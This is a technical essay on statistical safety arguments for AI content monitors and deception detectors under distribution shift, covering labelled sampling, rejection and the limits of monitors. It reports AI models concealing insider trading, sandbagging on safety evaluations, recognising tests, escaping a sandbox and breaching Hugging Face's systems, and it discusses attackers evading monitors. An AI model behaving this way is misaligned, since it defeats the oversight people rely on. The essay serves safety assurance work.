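A method can avoid all errors by rejecting every input, or be sound by refusing to certify any deployment, but neither supports a claim about a system in use. A safety argument therefore has to report the rejection rate in deployment next to the error limit. Completeness rules out a method that always refuses, but it only requires acceptance when the source and target inputs have identical distributions, which hardly ever happens. A harmless change, such as longer prompts, may lead to refusal, and an attacker could cause one on purpose by sending enough strange inputs. Rejecting individual inputs is more robust here, because Rejectron's limit on how many ordinary inputs it rejects holds whatever the attacker adds.

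Soundness limits the probability that the method accepts and returns a bad classifier, but not the share of acceptances that are wrong. If the developers test 20 separate weekly samples at δ = 5% and report the first acceptance, the probability of at least one wrong acceptance could be as high as 64%. A reviewer should therefore ask how many times the developers ran the test.

Neither acceptance nor a quiet alarm is evidence about whether the labelling rule has changed. In the example of the two policies, the method even has to accept in order to satisfy completeness. Goldwasser and colleagues state that their model assumes an unchanged rule and would not cover, for instance, a change in the legal definition of an illegal image. The argument therefore needs separate evidence, such as a comparison of the written policies, that the developer and the deployer agree on what counts as harmful.

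Finally, whatever handles the rejected inputs has to meet the condition that the monitor faced in the new language, an error rate of at most about 17.5%, so that error rate now has to be proved for the fallback. Passing rejected inputs through unchecked is safe only if few of them are harmful, and nobody has measured how many are.

Blocking all outputs in the new language lets no harmful ones through, but it wrongly stops every harmless one. If 2% of outputs in that language are harmful, the overall error limit rises to 6%. The developers could then defend a claim about missed harm, but not the original claim about errors, and their product would not work for anyone who uses that language. Goldwasser and colleagues warn about such uneven rejection and recommend collecting more diverse data when training data underrepresent a group, even at greater expense.

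The other fallback is to send rejected outputs to a person who reads the language or to a second classifier tested in it. At a million outputs a day, a 5% rejection rate means 50,000 reviews a day. Reviewers also make mistakes, and to find out whether they err on fewer than 17.5% of these outputs, the developers need a sample with labels they can trust.

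## Option five: label a sample of deployment inputs

The developers can also use a sample with trustworthy labels to test the monitor. The survey by Redko and colleagues lists the main hardness results in domain adaptation, and every impossibility theorem on the list assumes that the learner has no target labels. The two entries with labelled target data concern estimation and sample size. With target labels, the developers can support the 2% claim directly, but they must work out how many labels they need.

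### A direct test in deployment

The developers draw n outputs at random from the log of everything the monitor handled in, say, October. People who know the deployer's policy and can read the outputs decide the right verdict for each one, without seeing the monitor's verdict. The sample comes from P, so the exact binomial limit now applies to err_P(h). Calculating the limit involves no density ratio or hypothesis class, and the limit holds however much deployment differs from the test. Langford called the independence assumption unverifiable, but here the developers create independence by drawing at random, and a reviewer can check the records of the draw.

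A sample of 149 outputs with no errors is enough to prove a limit of 2%. But a monitor with a true error rate of 1% produces an error-free sample of that size only 22% of the time, so the developers would usually fail to prove that its error rate is below 2%, even though it is. A larger sample can allow for some errors. Each design in the table has at most a 5% chance of passing a monitor whose true error rate is 2% or more.

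| Labelled outputs | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true error is 1% | If it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% | 47% |
| 386 | 3 | 46% | 87% |
| 907 | 11 | 80% | 99.7% |
| 1,271 | 17 | 91% | over 99.9% |

The developers have to choose the sample size and the number of errors they will allow before they see any labels. Suppose they label 149 outputs, planning to pass the monitor if they find no errors. They find one, so they label 87 more because a test of 236 outputs allows one error. A monitor with a true error rate of 2% passes this two-step test 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

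### Labels aimed at the missing language

The developers already have 10,000 test labels, and their worst-case limit of 6.1% comes almost entirely from the 5% of outputs in the new language. They can therefore spend their labels there. With each limit at 97.5% confidence, the limit on the test error is again 1.21%. If 20 random outputs in the new language contain no errors, the limit on e, the monitor's error rate in that language, is 16.8%, and

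0.95 × 1.21% + 0.05 × 16.8% = 2.0%.

Labeling 20 inputs lowers the limit from 6.1% to 2%. Here too, it is wise to allow for errors in the sample. If e is really 5%, a sample of 20 will contain no errors only 36% of the time. A sample of 74 with up to six errors allowed would pass about 92% of the time.

The saving relative to the direct test depends on several assumptions about the other 95% of outputs:

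- They come from the same distribution as the test outputs, with no new topics, user groups or styles of attack.
- The deployer applies the same policy to them as the people who labelled the test set.
- The language detector puts outputs in the right group, including those that mix languages.
- The 5% share is accurate. If it comes from a pilot of only 1,000 outputs, the developers need about 30 clean labels instead of 20.

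The 20-label design also leaves no margin, so if even 0.1% of the other outputs are of a kind that was missing from the test and that the monitor always misjudges, the argument no longer supports the 2% claim. A reviewer who doubts the assumptions should ask for the direct test, which doesn't depend on them.

### What source labels are worth

In the calculation above, test labels are worth as much as deployment labels for the 95% and nothing for the new language. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure their worth when the goal is to learn a classifier. (They write P for the source and Q for the target, the reverse of the usage here.) The excess error of a classifier is the gap between its error and the lowest error in H. Their transfer exponent is a number ρ such that, for every classifier in H and some constant C,

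(excess target error)^ρ ≤ C × excess source error.

If ρ is 1, a classifier that is nearly the best on the source is nearly the best on the target too. If ρ is large, a tiny excess error on the source may go with a large one on the target. In the easiest case, where labels are almost free of noise, the excess target error that a learner can guarantee is about

the smaller of (D/n_Q)^(1/ρ) and D/n_P,

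where D is the VC dimension, n_Q the number of source labels and n_P the number of target labels, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. For D = 1 and ρ = 2, 10,000 source labels are worth about 100 target labels. With more than 100 target labels, the learner could ignore the source sample and lose little. With far fewer, it could ignore the target sample.

The result assumes a fixed class of finite VC dimension and a limit on label noise. It also assumes that the best classifier for the source is one of the best for the target. Without this, the source sample alone may leave an error that more source data cannot remove. The source and target inputs need not overlap. If H contains only flat boundaries through the origin, and the source and target inputs lie on spheres of different sizes, ρ is 1 although no input occurs in both. But for the missing language, no finite ρ exists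 if H contains two classifiers that agree on every test output and differ in the new language. Kpotufe's *Some Recent Insights on Transfer Learning* gives Siri as a practical example. Apple first trained it on speakers of American English, and by his account it took five or more years of new data and retraining before Siri could understand the more than 30 million non-native speakers in the United States.

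Developers don't know ρ in advance, but Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure for buying labels that doesn't require it. In each round, the learner spends about the same amount on source labels as on target labels, then doubles it for the next round. It stops when the target labels alone are enough, or when every classifier that fits the source labels nearly as well as the best one agrees with the best one on almost all unlabelled target inputs. The total cost is close to that of using only source labels or only target labels, whichever is less. For the monitor, classifiers that fit the test equally well could still disagree throughout the new language, so the learner would keep buying labels there.

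Like other guarantees for learning, these bound error only relative to the best classifier in H, so they help with retraining a monitor but cannot certify its error rate. After retraining, the developers still have to run the direct test on labels not used in training.

### Letting a model do part of the labelling

A second model, or judge, can give its own verdict on every deployment output at little cost. Its verdicts alone prove nothing, because nobody knows its error rate in deployment. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how a small labelled sample can correct them. Applied to the monitor, the estimate of the target error is

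share of all outputs where the judge disagrees with the monitor

+ share of labelled outputs where the monitor is wrong

− share of labelled outputs where the judge disagrees with the monitor.

Suppose the judge disagrees with the monitor on 1.8% of 100,000 outputs. In a labelled sample of 1,000, the monitor is wrong on 10 outputs and the judge disagrees on 18. The estimate of the monitor's error rate is 1.8% + 1.0% − 1.8% = 1.0%. The judge's false objections occur at the same rate in both groups on average, so they cancel, and the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. This requires that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the same deployment and that the judge has not learned from them.

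A good judge makes the estimate more precise. In six applications, from galaxy images to census data, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed between 15% and 60% fewer labels to establish a finding. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, for example, they needed 189 labels instead of 449. As a rule of thumb for planning, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the predictions and the truth (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*).

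For a rare event, R² depends mainly on how often the judge objects to correct verdicts. Take a monitor that errs on 1% of outputs and a judge that catches 80% of those errors. Chen and colleagues' formula gives an R² of 71% if the judge wrongly objects to 0.1% of correct verdicts, 35% if it objects to 1%, and 10% if it objects to 5%. The developers would need about 290, 650 or 900 labels, respectively, instead of 1,000.

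The savings are least reliable when labels are few. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight estimated from the labelled data, and claims that the resulting intervals are always better than those from labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds only in the limit of many labels. For normally distributed data with n labels, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.08 for 149 labels and 0.24 for 20. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, but that estimating the weight from the same labels that correct the judge can make the intervals too narrow. Training the predictor on those labels has a similar effect. In a simulation with 200 labels in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), intervals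 meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so 87.1% of the time. Using separate parts of the data for fitting and correction raised this to 94.0%.

The usual interval also relies on a normal approximation. If the monitor is right on all 149 labelled outputs and the judge agrees every time, that approximation treats the correction as exact. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a version that is valid at any sample size, and a safety argument should use that or the plain binomial limit.

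The method also extends to labelled data from a different distribution, but only under covariate shift with a known density ratio or under label shift. One test counted plankton in images from 2014 using labels from 2013, assuming label shift, and the resulting interval contained the count from hand labels. Using this extension for the monitor would reintroduce the assumptions that the new language violates.

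### Rare harm and wrong labels

Testing the miss rate takes many more labels than testing overall error. To show that the monitor misses at most 2% of harmful outputs, the developers need to label 149 harmful outputs and find that the monitor caught all of them. A random sample would need about 7,450 outputs to include that many if 2% of deployment outputs are harmful, and about 149,000 if 0.1% are. The developers can't save labels by checking only flagged outputs, because the misses are among the outputs the monitor passed.

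The 20 clean labels in the new language are therefore weak evidence about harm. If 2% of outputs in that language are harmful, a random sample of 20 will contain no harmful outputs about two times out of three, so a monitor that flags nothing would pass the test that often.

Labels can also be wrong. If a share η of the labels are wrong, the measured error rate can differ from the true one by up to η. With η = 1%, the developers have to show a measured rate of at most 1%, which takes 299 labelled inputs with no measured errors instead of 149. They also need evidence that η is at most 1%. If labellers make mistakes independently of the monitor, a good monitor looks worse than it is. Mistakes that labellers share with the monitor are more dangerous because they hide its errors. For example, a labeller who relies on machine translation may overlook the same coded phrases as the monitor.

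Using a language model as the labeller increases η. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, a language model that applied a written safety policy agreed with human labels on about 92% of items in one dataset and 93% in another. The disagreement, about 7–8%, is three to four times the error rate claimed for the monitor.

### Before release and after the sample

Developers have no deployment outputs to label before release, so they can use a staged release, in which they open the system to a small share of users, label a sample of outputs, and widen access only if the monitor passes. Starting with, for example, 1% of the eventual users limits the damage even if the monitor fails badly.

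Developers have reason to expect later users to behave like the early ones if they choose the early ones at random and a few heavy users don't dominate the traffic, but not if they start with one country or with volunteers. In that case, when access grows from 1% to 10% of users, nine tenths of the outputs may be unlike anything in the sample, and the worst-case limit is again above 90%. Even random selection doesn't cover attackers who wait for the full release, so each stage needs its own sample.

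A labeled sample of October's outputs supports a claim only about October's error rate. If 3% of November's outputs are of a new kind, the two-worlds argument applies again, with October as the source distribution. An upper limit of 2% on the error rate then rises to about 5%, even if the other 97% of outputs have not changed.

Developers can repeat the sample every month. To be 95% confident that all twelve limits in a year hold, they need 272 outputs with no errors in each sample, instead of 149. They can also label a few random outputs every day. At ten a day, a kind of output that makes up 5% of traffic has a 95% chance of appearing among the labelled outputs within six days. A kind that makes up 0.1% takes about 300 days to reach the same chance.

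Neither schedule gives a limit on the error rate of future outputs. A claim about next month needs an assumption about how much can change before the next sample, and sampling more often makes that assumption easier to defend. Shift alarms can prompt extra samples between scheduled ones, but the scheduled samples are still needed when no alarm goes off.

### Repairing a classifier within a label budget

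*Regime-Conditional Verification*, published in August 2026, uses labels to repair a safety classifier after a shift. The method adds two small predictors that read the classifier's internal state. One estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong under the deployer's policy, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong and raises an alarm when signs of error become more frequent. After an alarm, the developers label 300 recent items and refit the predictors, leaving the classifier unchanged. They accept the repair if, on 300 further labelled items, the share of harm caught is at most 5 percentage points below its earlier level and the share of harmless items blocked is at most 5 points above. Otherwise they label another 300 and try again. If the repair still fails after four rounds, they retrain the classifier.

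The test used Llama Guard 3 and simulated 100 episodes, each adding one of ten unfamiliar categories of harm to ordinary traffic. The repair succeeded in 79 episodes, 64 of them in the first round. The median number of labels used was 600, and the maximum was 1,500. With up to 3,720 labels, the repair succeeded in 87 episodes, so the other 13 probably failed because of the predictors or the classifier's representation.

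This is useful evidence about what maintenance requires, but the acceptance test is much less strict than a proof of the 2% claim. The measured share of harm caught has a standard error of 3 to 7 points. All four rounds also use the same 300 items for acceptance, so a poor repair has several chances to pass by luck. In 8 of the 79 accepted repairs, the system caught less harm on those items than before the repair. The labels came from a language model, and the traffic consisted of single exchanges in English.

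The alarm also came late. The new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic when the alarm fired, more than twice the share of the monitor's missing language. In another test, which introduced several categories in succession, the last category raised no alarm in two of the five sequences. Nobody collected labels for those categories, so their effect on the error rate is unknown.

Before any drift, the corrected classifier disagreed with the policy on 5.7% of items in this dataset. At that rate, a random sample of 300 would contain about 17 errors, and the 95% limit would be about 8.4%. Developers who use such a loop would still have to draw a fresh random sample after each repair and compute the limit from it.

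## Writing and reviewing the safety argument: which assumption can be defended

The writer of a safety argument chooses one of the five options, or several for different parts of the traffic, and a reviewer has to decide whether the assumption behind each choice is believable. Ben David and colleagues set three requirements for an assumption about shift. An expert in the subject should be able to judge whether, and to what extent, it holds for the task. It should also have a precise mathematical form and be strong enough to yield a guarantee. Their impression in 2010 was that very few of the assumptions in use met all three requirements, and their own theorems cover only the third.

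Covariate shift is a precise assumption that an expert can often judge, but it gives no guarantee on its own. A small joint error λ gives a guarantee if the discrepancy is also small, but even someone who knows everything about harmful text can't say whether a class of neural networks contains a rule whose errors in testing and deployment add up to less than 0.8%. An expert might be able to say that coding questions won't become five times as common, but probably not that this holds for every possible input. Label shift can meet all three requirements if the expert knows how the inputs arise, as a doctor does in an epidemic. A random sample of deployment outputs also meets them, because the reviewer only has to judge how the developers drew and labelled it.

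### What a small violation costs

No assumption about real traffic is exactly true, so a reviewer also needs to know what happens to the limit when the assumption is slightly wrong.

| Option | Assumption | What could refute it | What could confirm it | If it is slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | Labels keep their meaning, and no input is more than B times as likely in deployment as in testing | A kind of input that is common in deployment and missing from the test; a classifier that separates the two sets of inputs too well | For the inputs, records showing that the developers drew the test set from deployment traffic by a known rule; for the labels, only deployment labels | Each 1% of outputs outside the covered region adds up to 1 point |
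| 2. One good rule | Some classifier in H is accurate in both places | Test labels that no classifier in H predicts well enough | Deployment labels | Each point of λ adds 1 point |
| 3. Stable classes | Harmful outputs look as they did in the test, and so do harmless ones | Scores or languages in proportions that no mixture of the two classes could produce | Deployment labels for each class | For this monitor, each 1% of outputs that fits neither class adds up to about 1 point |
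| 4. Rejection | One rule in H is right everywhere, and the fallback is accurate on rejected inputs | Test labels that no rule in H fits | Deployment labels, including labels for rejected inputs | If the best rule errs on 1%, no method can guarantee both errors and rejections below 3.5% |
| 5. Labelled sample | The draw was random, the labels are right, and later traffic resembles the sample | A second round of labelling; the next sample | Records of the draw; nothing in advance for later traffic | Each 1% of wrong labels or new kinds of output adds up to 1 point |

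In most rows, a violation that affects 1% of outputs adds at most about one percentage point to the error rate. The monitor's margin of 0.8 points therefore leaves room for a violation that affects 0.8% of its outputs, whichever of these options the developers choose. The options differ more in the confirmation column. Confirming options two, three and four requires deployment labels, and developers who have a random sample of those can compute a limit directly. Without such labels, developers can only try to refute the assumption and, if they don't succeed, report how thoroughly they tested it.

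### A content filter on logged traffic

A chat service or e-mail provider usually stores the messages its filter has classified. The developers can take a random sample from this log, have people label it and compute a binomial limit on the error rate, so Option five holds. The sample has to include messages the filter let through.

OpenAI does something similar with the monitors on its AI agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, activation probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, screen the activity first. A random 5% of what they pass then gets further review.

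Suppose such probes pass a million items in a week, so 50,000 of them go to review, and the review finds 5 cases of real misconduct. The 95% upper limit on the misconduct rate among passed items is about 0.021%, or 210 items in the million. But if the probes correctly flagged 1,000 items in the same week, 210 misses would mean a miss rate of 17%. If the reviewer notices only half of the bad items it sees, the limit rises to 420 misses, or a miss rate of 30%.

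At OpenAI, the next reviewer is an AI model, so its errors matter in the same way. Traffic from frontier reinforcement learning runs (in which a model learns from rewards for completed tasks) and from internal use of the coding agent Codex skips the probes and goes straight to that reviewer. The 5% sample does not measure what the reviewer misses in this traffic. To measure that, people would have to label a random sample of what the reviewer passed.

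The writer of the argument has to concede three things even in this favourable case. Some traffic may be missing from the log, for example because a customer forbids storage, and if 3% is missing, the limit rises by up to 3 percentage points. Some labels will be wrong. The limit also applies only to the period the developers sampled, so the writer has to state when the argument expires.

### A detector of deception on a newer model

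Developers might test a detector of deceptive outputs on examples they constructed, for instance by instructing a model to lie, and then want to use it on a newer model that nobody has instructed to lie. The inputs would then come from a different model, and any deception in them would be natural rather than constructed.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, measured part of the first change. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and another used simple role-play. They then tested the probes on responses in which the same model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. In these tests, a randomly chosen deceptive response scored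 higher than a randomly chosen honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time. With the cut-off set to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chat, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

These are good results for a probe tested in new situations, but the researchers call the performance insufficient as a robust defence. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a million replies contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe catches at least 95 of them but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. The researchers also chose the test settings, and all the responses came from one model.

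A broader test gave worse results. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* from 72,863 lies and honest responses by four open models, in seven datasets that differ in why the model lies and what the lie is about. The three detection methods they tested systematically missed certain kinds of lie, especially when a reader cannot tell from the transcript alone whether the model lied.

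The same text can have different correct labels for two models. If the file still exists, "I have deleted the file" is a mistake if the model believes it and a lie if the model knows better. The covariate shift assumption therefore fails for any detector that uses only the text. A probe also uses internal activations, but a newer model has different activations, so the developers have to train a new probe, and the old probe's test results don't apply to the new one.

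The seven datasets are also too few to prove much. Suppose a detector worked on all seven and, generously, that they were a random draw from the kinds of lie that matter. At 95% confidence, the detector could still fail on up to 35% of kinds. Lowering that limit to 5% would require testing it on 59 kinds without a failure.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing probe designs did badly on inputs much longer than the training examples, so they had to develop new ones. The performance of text safety classifiers under shift is also uneven. CREST kept its accuracy in languages it had not trained on, while Llama Guard 3 did badly on paraphrased prompts in Leong's tests. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a detector that handles one kind of shift will handle another.

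None of the first four options holds for this detector. A classifier can usually tell constructed examples from natural ones, so the density ratio is not small. Sometimes the model under test can tell them apart too. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which alone would make its test outputs differ from its deployment outputs. Label shift is ruled out because nobody has grounds to assume that lies told on instruction look like lies told without it. A method that rejects unfamiliar inputs may reject most of the new model's outputs.

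Option five holds for the false-alarm rate, which is half of the claim. The developers can run the detector on 10,000 random replies by the new model without labelling any of them. If it flags 100, the false-alarm rate is at most about 1.2%, even if every flagged reply was honest, provided that nearly all replies are honest. To limit the miss rate, the developers need reliably labelled examples of natural deception by the new model. Until they have some, the upper limit on the miss rate is 100%.

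Developers who lack such examples often replay past incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI tested a new monitoring system on a few internal environments where a model had previously taken misaligned actions. The system caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low-severity. Later in the year, OpenAI replayed the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. In a new incident in September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes.

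The September case is the better evidence because it was new, but it is only one case. Replays show that a monitor now catches what an earlier one missed. They can't establish a miss rate for deployment, because a replay set contains only incidents that somebody noticed. Even if a monitor caught 20 out of 20 incidents drawn at random from all incidents, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be about 14%. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists audits of current internal traffic among its methods. Of this evidence, only those audits could support a limit on the miss rate, and only if the auditors choose the traffic at random.

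Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, points out that a fault can be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. Even after 10,000 evaluations without a failure, there could be up to 300 failures in a million uses. The writer of the safety argument should therefore concede that the detector's miss rate is unknown and base the claim about harm on something else, such as evidence that the model is incapable of causing it.

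### A perception classifier inside a declared domain

In aviation, the manufacturer can decide where a classifier operates, such as one that finds the runway in camera images during an approach. Under the 2024 concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, the applicant defines an "operational design domain", the range of conditions for which the component is designed. The domain guides the selection of training and test data and the monitoring of inputs in service. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) propose defining the domain by the parameters of the data instead of the scenarios that makers of self-driving cars use.

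Coverage is a defensible assumption here because the aircraft can switch the system off outside the domain. EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells by its operating parameters and counting the data points in each cell. For example, four parameters (distance, approach angle, time of day and visibility) with five ranges each make 625 cells. If the developers prove an error limit of 2% in every cell, the limit holds for any mix of cells, so they don't need to know how often it will be foggy or estimate the density ratio between cells.

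This approach requires many labelled images. For all 625 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, the classifier must label 467 images in each cell without an error, or about 290,000 in total. Six parameters with ten ranges each would make a million cells and require more than 800 million images, so the approach is practical for a few broad parameters. Within a cell, the developers still have to assume that images in service come from the same distribution as the test images, and EASA notes that nobody can list all the possible backgrounds of an image.

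EASA proposes further checks for what the parameters leave out. One is to project the data onto two or three dimensions and look for empty spaces, which could miss a gap along any other dimension. Another is a function that should give a high probability to data from inside the domain and a low one to data from outside. It needs no labels and can also be used to reject inputs in flight. If the inputs it wrongly lets through from outside the domain make up 0.5% of all inputs, they add at most 0.5 percentage points to the limit on the error rate.

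A reviewer should also check what counts as one example. EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the training set and the data to be an independent sample. Two frames from the same landing are different data points but far from independent. If 10,000 images come from 100 landings and the classifier succeeded on all of them, the safe approach is to count 100 successes, which limits the share of landings with a failure to about 3%.

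The writer of the safety argument still has to concede that the domain's parameters don't describe everything in it, such as an ageing camera or a newly painted runway, and that whatever decides whether the aircraft has left the domain can make errors. The labelling rule is a smaller worry than it is for a monitor of harmful text, because people may mislabel a runway but don't disagree about what a runway is.

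### Inputs chosen to cause errors

Some attackers can choose the classifier's inputs. They can repeat any input it misclassifies and invent new attacks, which defeats Options one and three and any labelled sample that the developers drew before the attack. The cell-by-cell method from aviation also fails, because attackers can search for the worst input within a cell.

Rejection is the only one of the five options with a guarantee that holds for chosen inputs. That guarantee requires a class H that contains a perfect rule and is simple enough to search, and no one can show that the class for a large neural network meets both conditions.

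The developers can still limit how much traffic an attacker controls. If account checks keep hostile traffic below 0.5% of the total, and the rest resembles the test data, the monitor's overall error rate is at most about 1.7%, as with the new product in Option three. The 2% claim still holds, but it would hold even if every attack succeeded, so the overall error rate is the wrong quantity for this case. The developers have to acknowledge in the safety argument that the miss rate on inputs chosen by an attacker has no proven limit below 100%.

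Developers often respond with several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers arranged so that if one safeguard fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alert. This is sensible engineering, but a reviewer should check how the layers' miss rates are combined. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful outputs, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent and up to 10% when the same outputs get past both, and an attacker will look for those outputs. The writer should multiply miss rates only when tests of both layers together support doing so, and should prefer layers that don't rely on classification, such as removing the system's access to whatever a missed output could damage.

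### Where existing guidance puts the assumption

Guidance on safety cases generally ties the claim to a context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case in terms of deployment in a given context, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it in terms of a particular training or deployment context. Naming the context amounts to naming the target distribution P. The guidance differs in how much it requires about the link between P and the test data.

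EASA comes closest to writing the link down. Its concept paper treats data as representative if they are an independent sample from the input space, "according to the right distribution", which is the assumption P = Q for the inputs. EASA concedes that reliable information about how often events occur in the domain is hard to get, and that assessing completeness takes extensive expert judgement in most cases. It also advises applicants to set the requirements for a statistical check before choosing the check, so that they don't justify the choice afterwards. The concept paper is early guidance and isn't binding. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that it gives only limited help with turning assumptions about operation into evidence about the learned component, and that defining the domain is still a key difficulty.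 In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, and in its 2026 summary for aviation authorities it still asks for evidence that a system works "within its declared operational domain".

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) of the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. Each of its six stages, from scoping to deployment, produces part of the safety argument. Developers first describe the operating environment, then derive data requirements from it, and in the deployment stage check that their assumptions about the system and environment still hold in operation. This makes the assumptions explicit and gives someone responsibility for monitoring them. AMLAS is less explicit about how to interpret the test error. It asks for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and a balanced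 test set deliberately overrepresents rare cases. Its overall error rate therefore has to be reweighted to estimate the error rate in deployment, which requires the assumptions of Option one.

AISI's early work mostly avoids relying on a monitor's error rate by arguing that the model can't do the harm in the first place. In August 2024, AISI held that the models of the time lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability evaluations were enough. In November 2024, it followed with a template for showing that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. These arguments still have to extend test results to deployment, by assuming that the evaluators got as much out of the model as any later user will. That assumption gets harder to defend as models improve.

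The safety case sketch based on debate, a later AISI work, more directly states a claim about error in deployment and relies on continued training to support it. EASA currently accepts no system that learns in operation, because its guidelines don't yet address such systems. If the classifier stays fixed, the test results still describe that classifier but may go out of date, while continued training can correct errors but produces a new, untested classifier. A writer should say which approach the safety argument relies on and give the evidence that approach needs.

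OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability adds complexity. The guidelines call for live monitoring with high recall, meaning a low miss rate. As The Indian Express notes, they cover only training, not deployment inside or outside the company, so they do not have to address the step from test to deployment. They also do not state the distribution on which recall is measured.

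OpenAI covered that step in November, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. This staged release makes a shift easier to notice. But the design leaves a gap, because OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, for good reasons, and customers then use them with it. Except when containment fails, a monitor's record from training contains no example of a model misusing the real internet, so the source probability of those actions is close to zero. Internal deployment can fill the gap only if employees use the models with the same access as customers and someone labels a random sample of what happens. OpenAI also reports that it monitors most internal and external deployment settings, and a reviewer would want to know what share of use happens in the settings it doesn't monitor.

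### The reviewer's questions, in order

One objection to safety cases, also raised in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, is that building an argument for safety invites motivated reasoning. A reviewer can counter this by asking for attempts to refute the argument. The questions below start with those that are easy to answer and can end the review early.

1. Which error does the claim limit (all errors, misses or false alarms), on what traffic and between what dates?
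2. Who decides what the right label is, and did the people who labelled the test follow the deployer's policy?
3. Did the developers draw the labelled examples at random from that traffic? If so, the reviewer needs only the records of the draw, the evidence on label quality, the number of samples the developers took before this one, and questions 7 to 9.
4. If not, what exactly do the developers assume about the relation between test and deployment? The answer should be an equation or an inequality, with numbers, because "similar" and "representative" could mean any of the five options.
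5. What did the developers do to refute the assumption, and did they fix the pass mark beforehand? At the least, they should list the languages, topics, lengths, user groups and model versions that occur in deployment and are rare in the test, and train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.
6. What share of deployment does the assumption leave out, and does the limit count all of it as errors?
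7. Who could gain from an error, and can they choose the inputs? If they can, the argument should claim no miss rate for them.
8. What happens to inputs that the classifier rejects, and what stands between a missed output and actual harm?
9. Which events end the validity of the argument (a new model, a new market, a new policy), and when is the next labelled sample due?

The monitor made 100 errors in 10,000 outputs on the original test. For that test, the answer to question 3 is no, and the new language alone uses up more than the margin in question 6, so the developers would do better to draw a new sample. The paragraph in their safety argument could then read as follows, with invented results.

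> This argument sets an upper limit on the monitor's overall error rate for the outputs it handled in October. The developers fixed a sample size of 1,271 and a maximum of 10 errors, then drew one random sample from the complete log. Trained readers labelled it under the deployer's policy without seeing the monitor's verdicts. The monitor made 8 errors in the whole sample, which included 62 outputs in the language missing from the original test. A senior reader rechecked 740 randomly chosen labels and found none wrong. Allowing for up to 0.5% of wrong labels, the error rate in October was at most 1.8%, with 95% confidence. The argument supports a 2% limit for November only if at most 0.2% of November's outputs are of a kind absent from October's, which the developers will test with a new sample on 1 December. The monitor flagged all 25 harmful outputs in the sample, but with so few, its miss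 rate may still be as high as 11%. The argument sets no limit on the miss rate when people choose their inputs to defeat the monitor.
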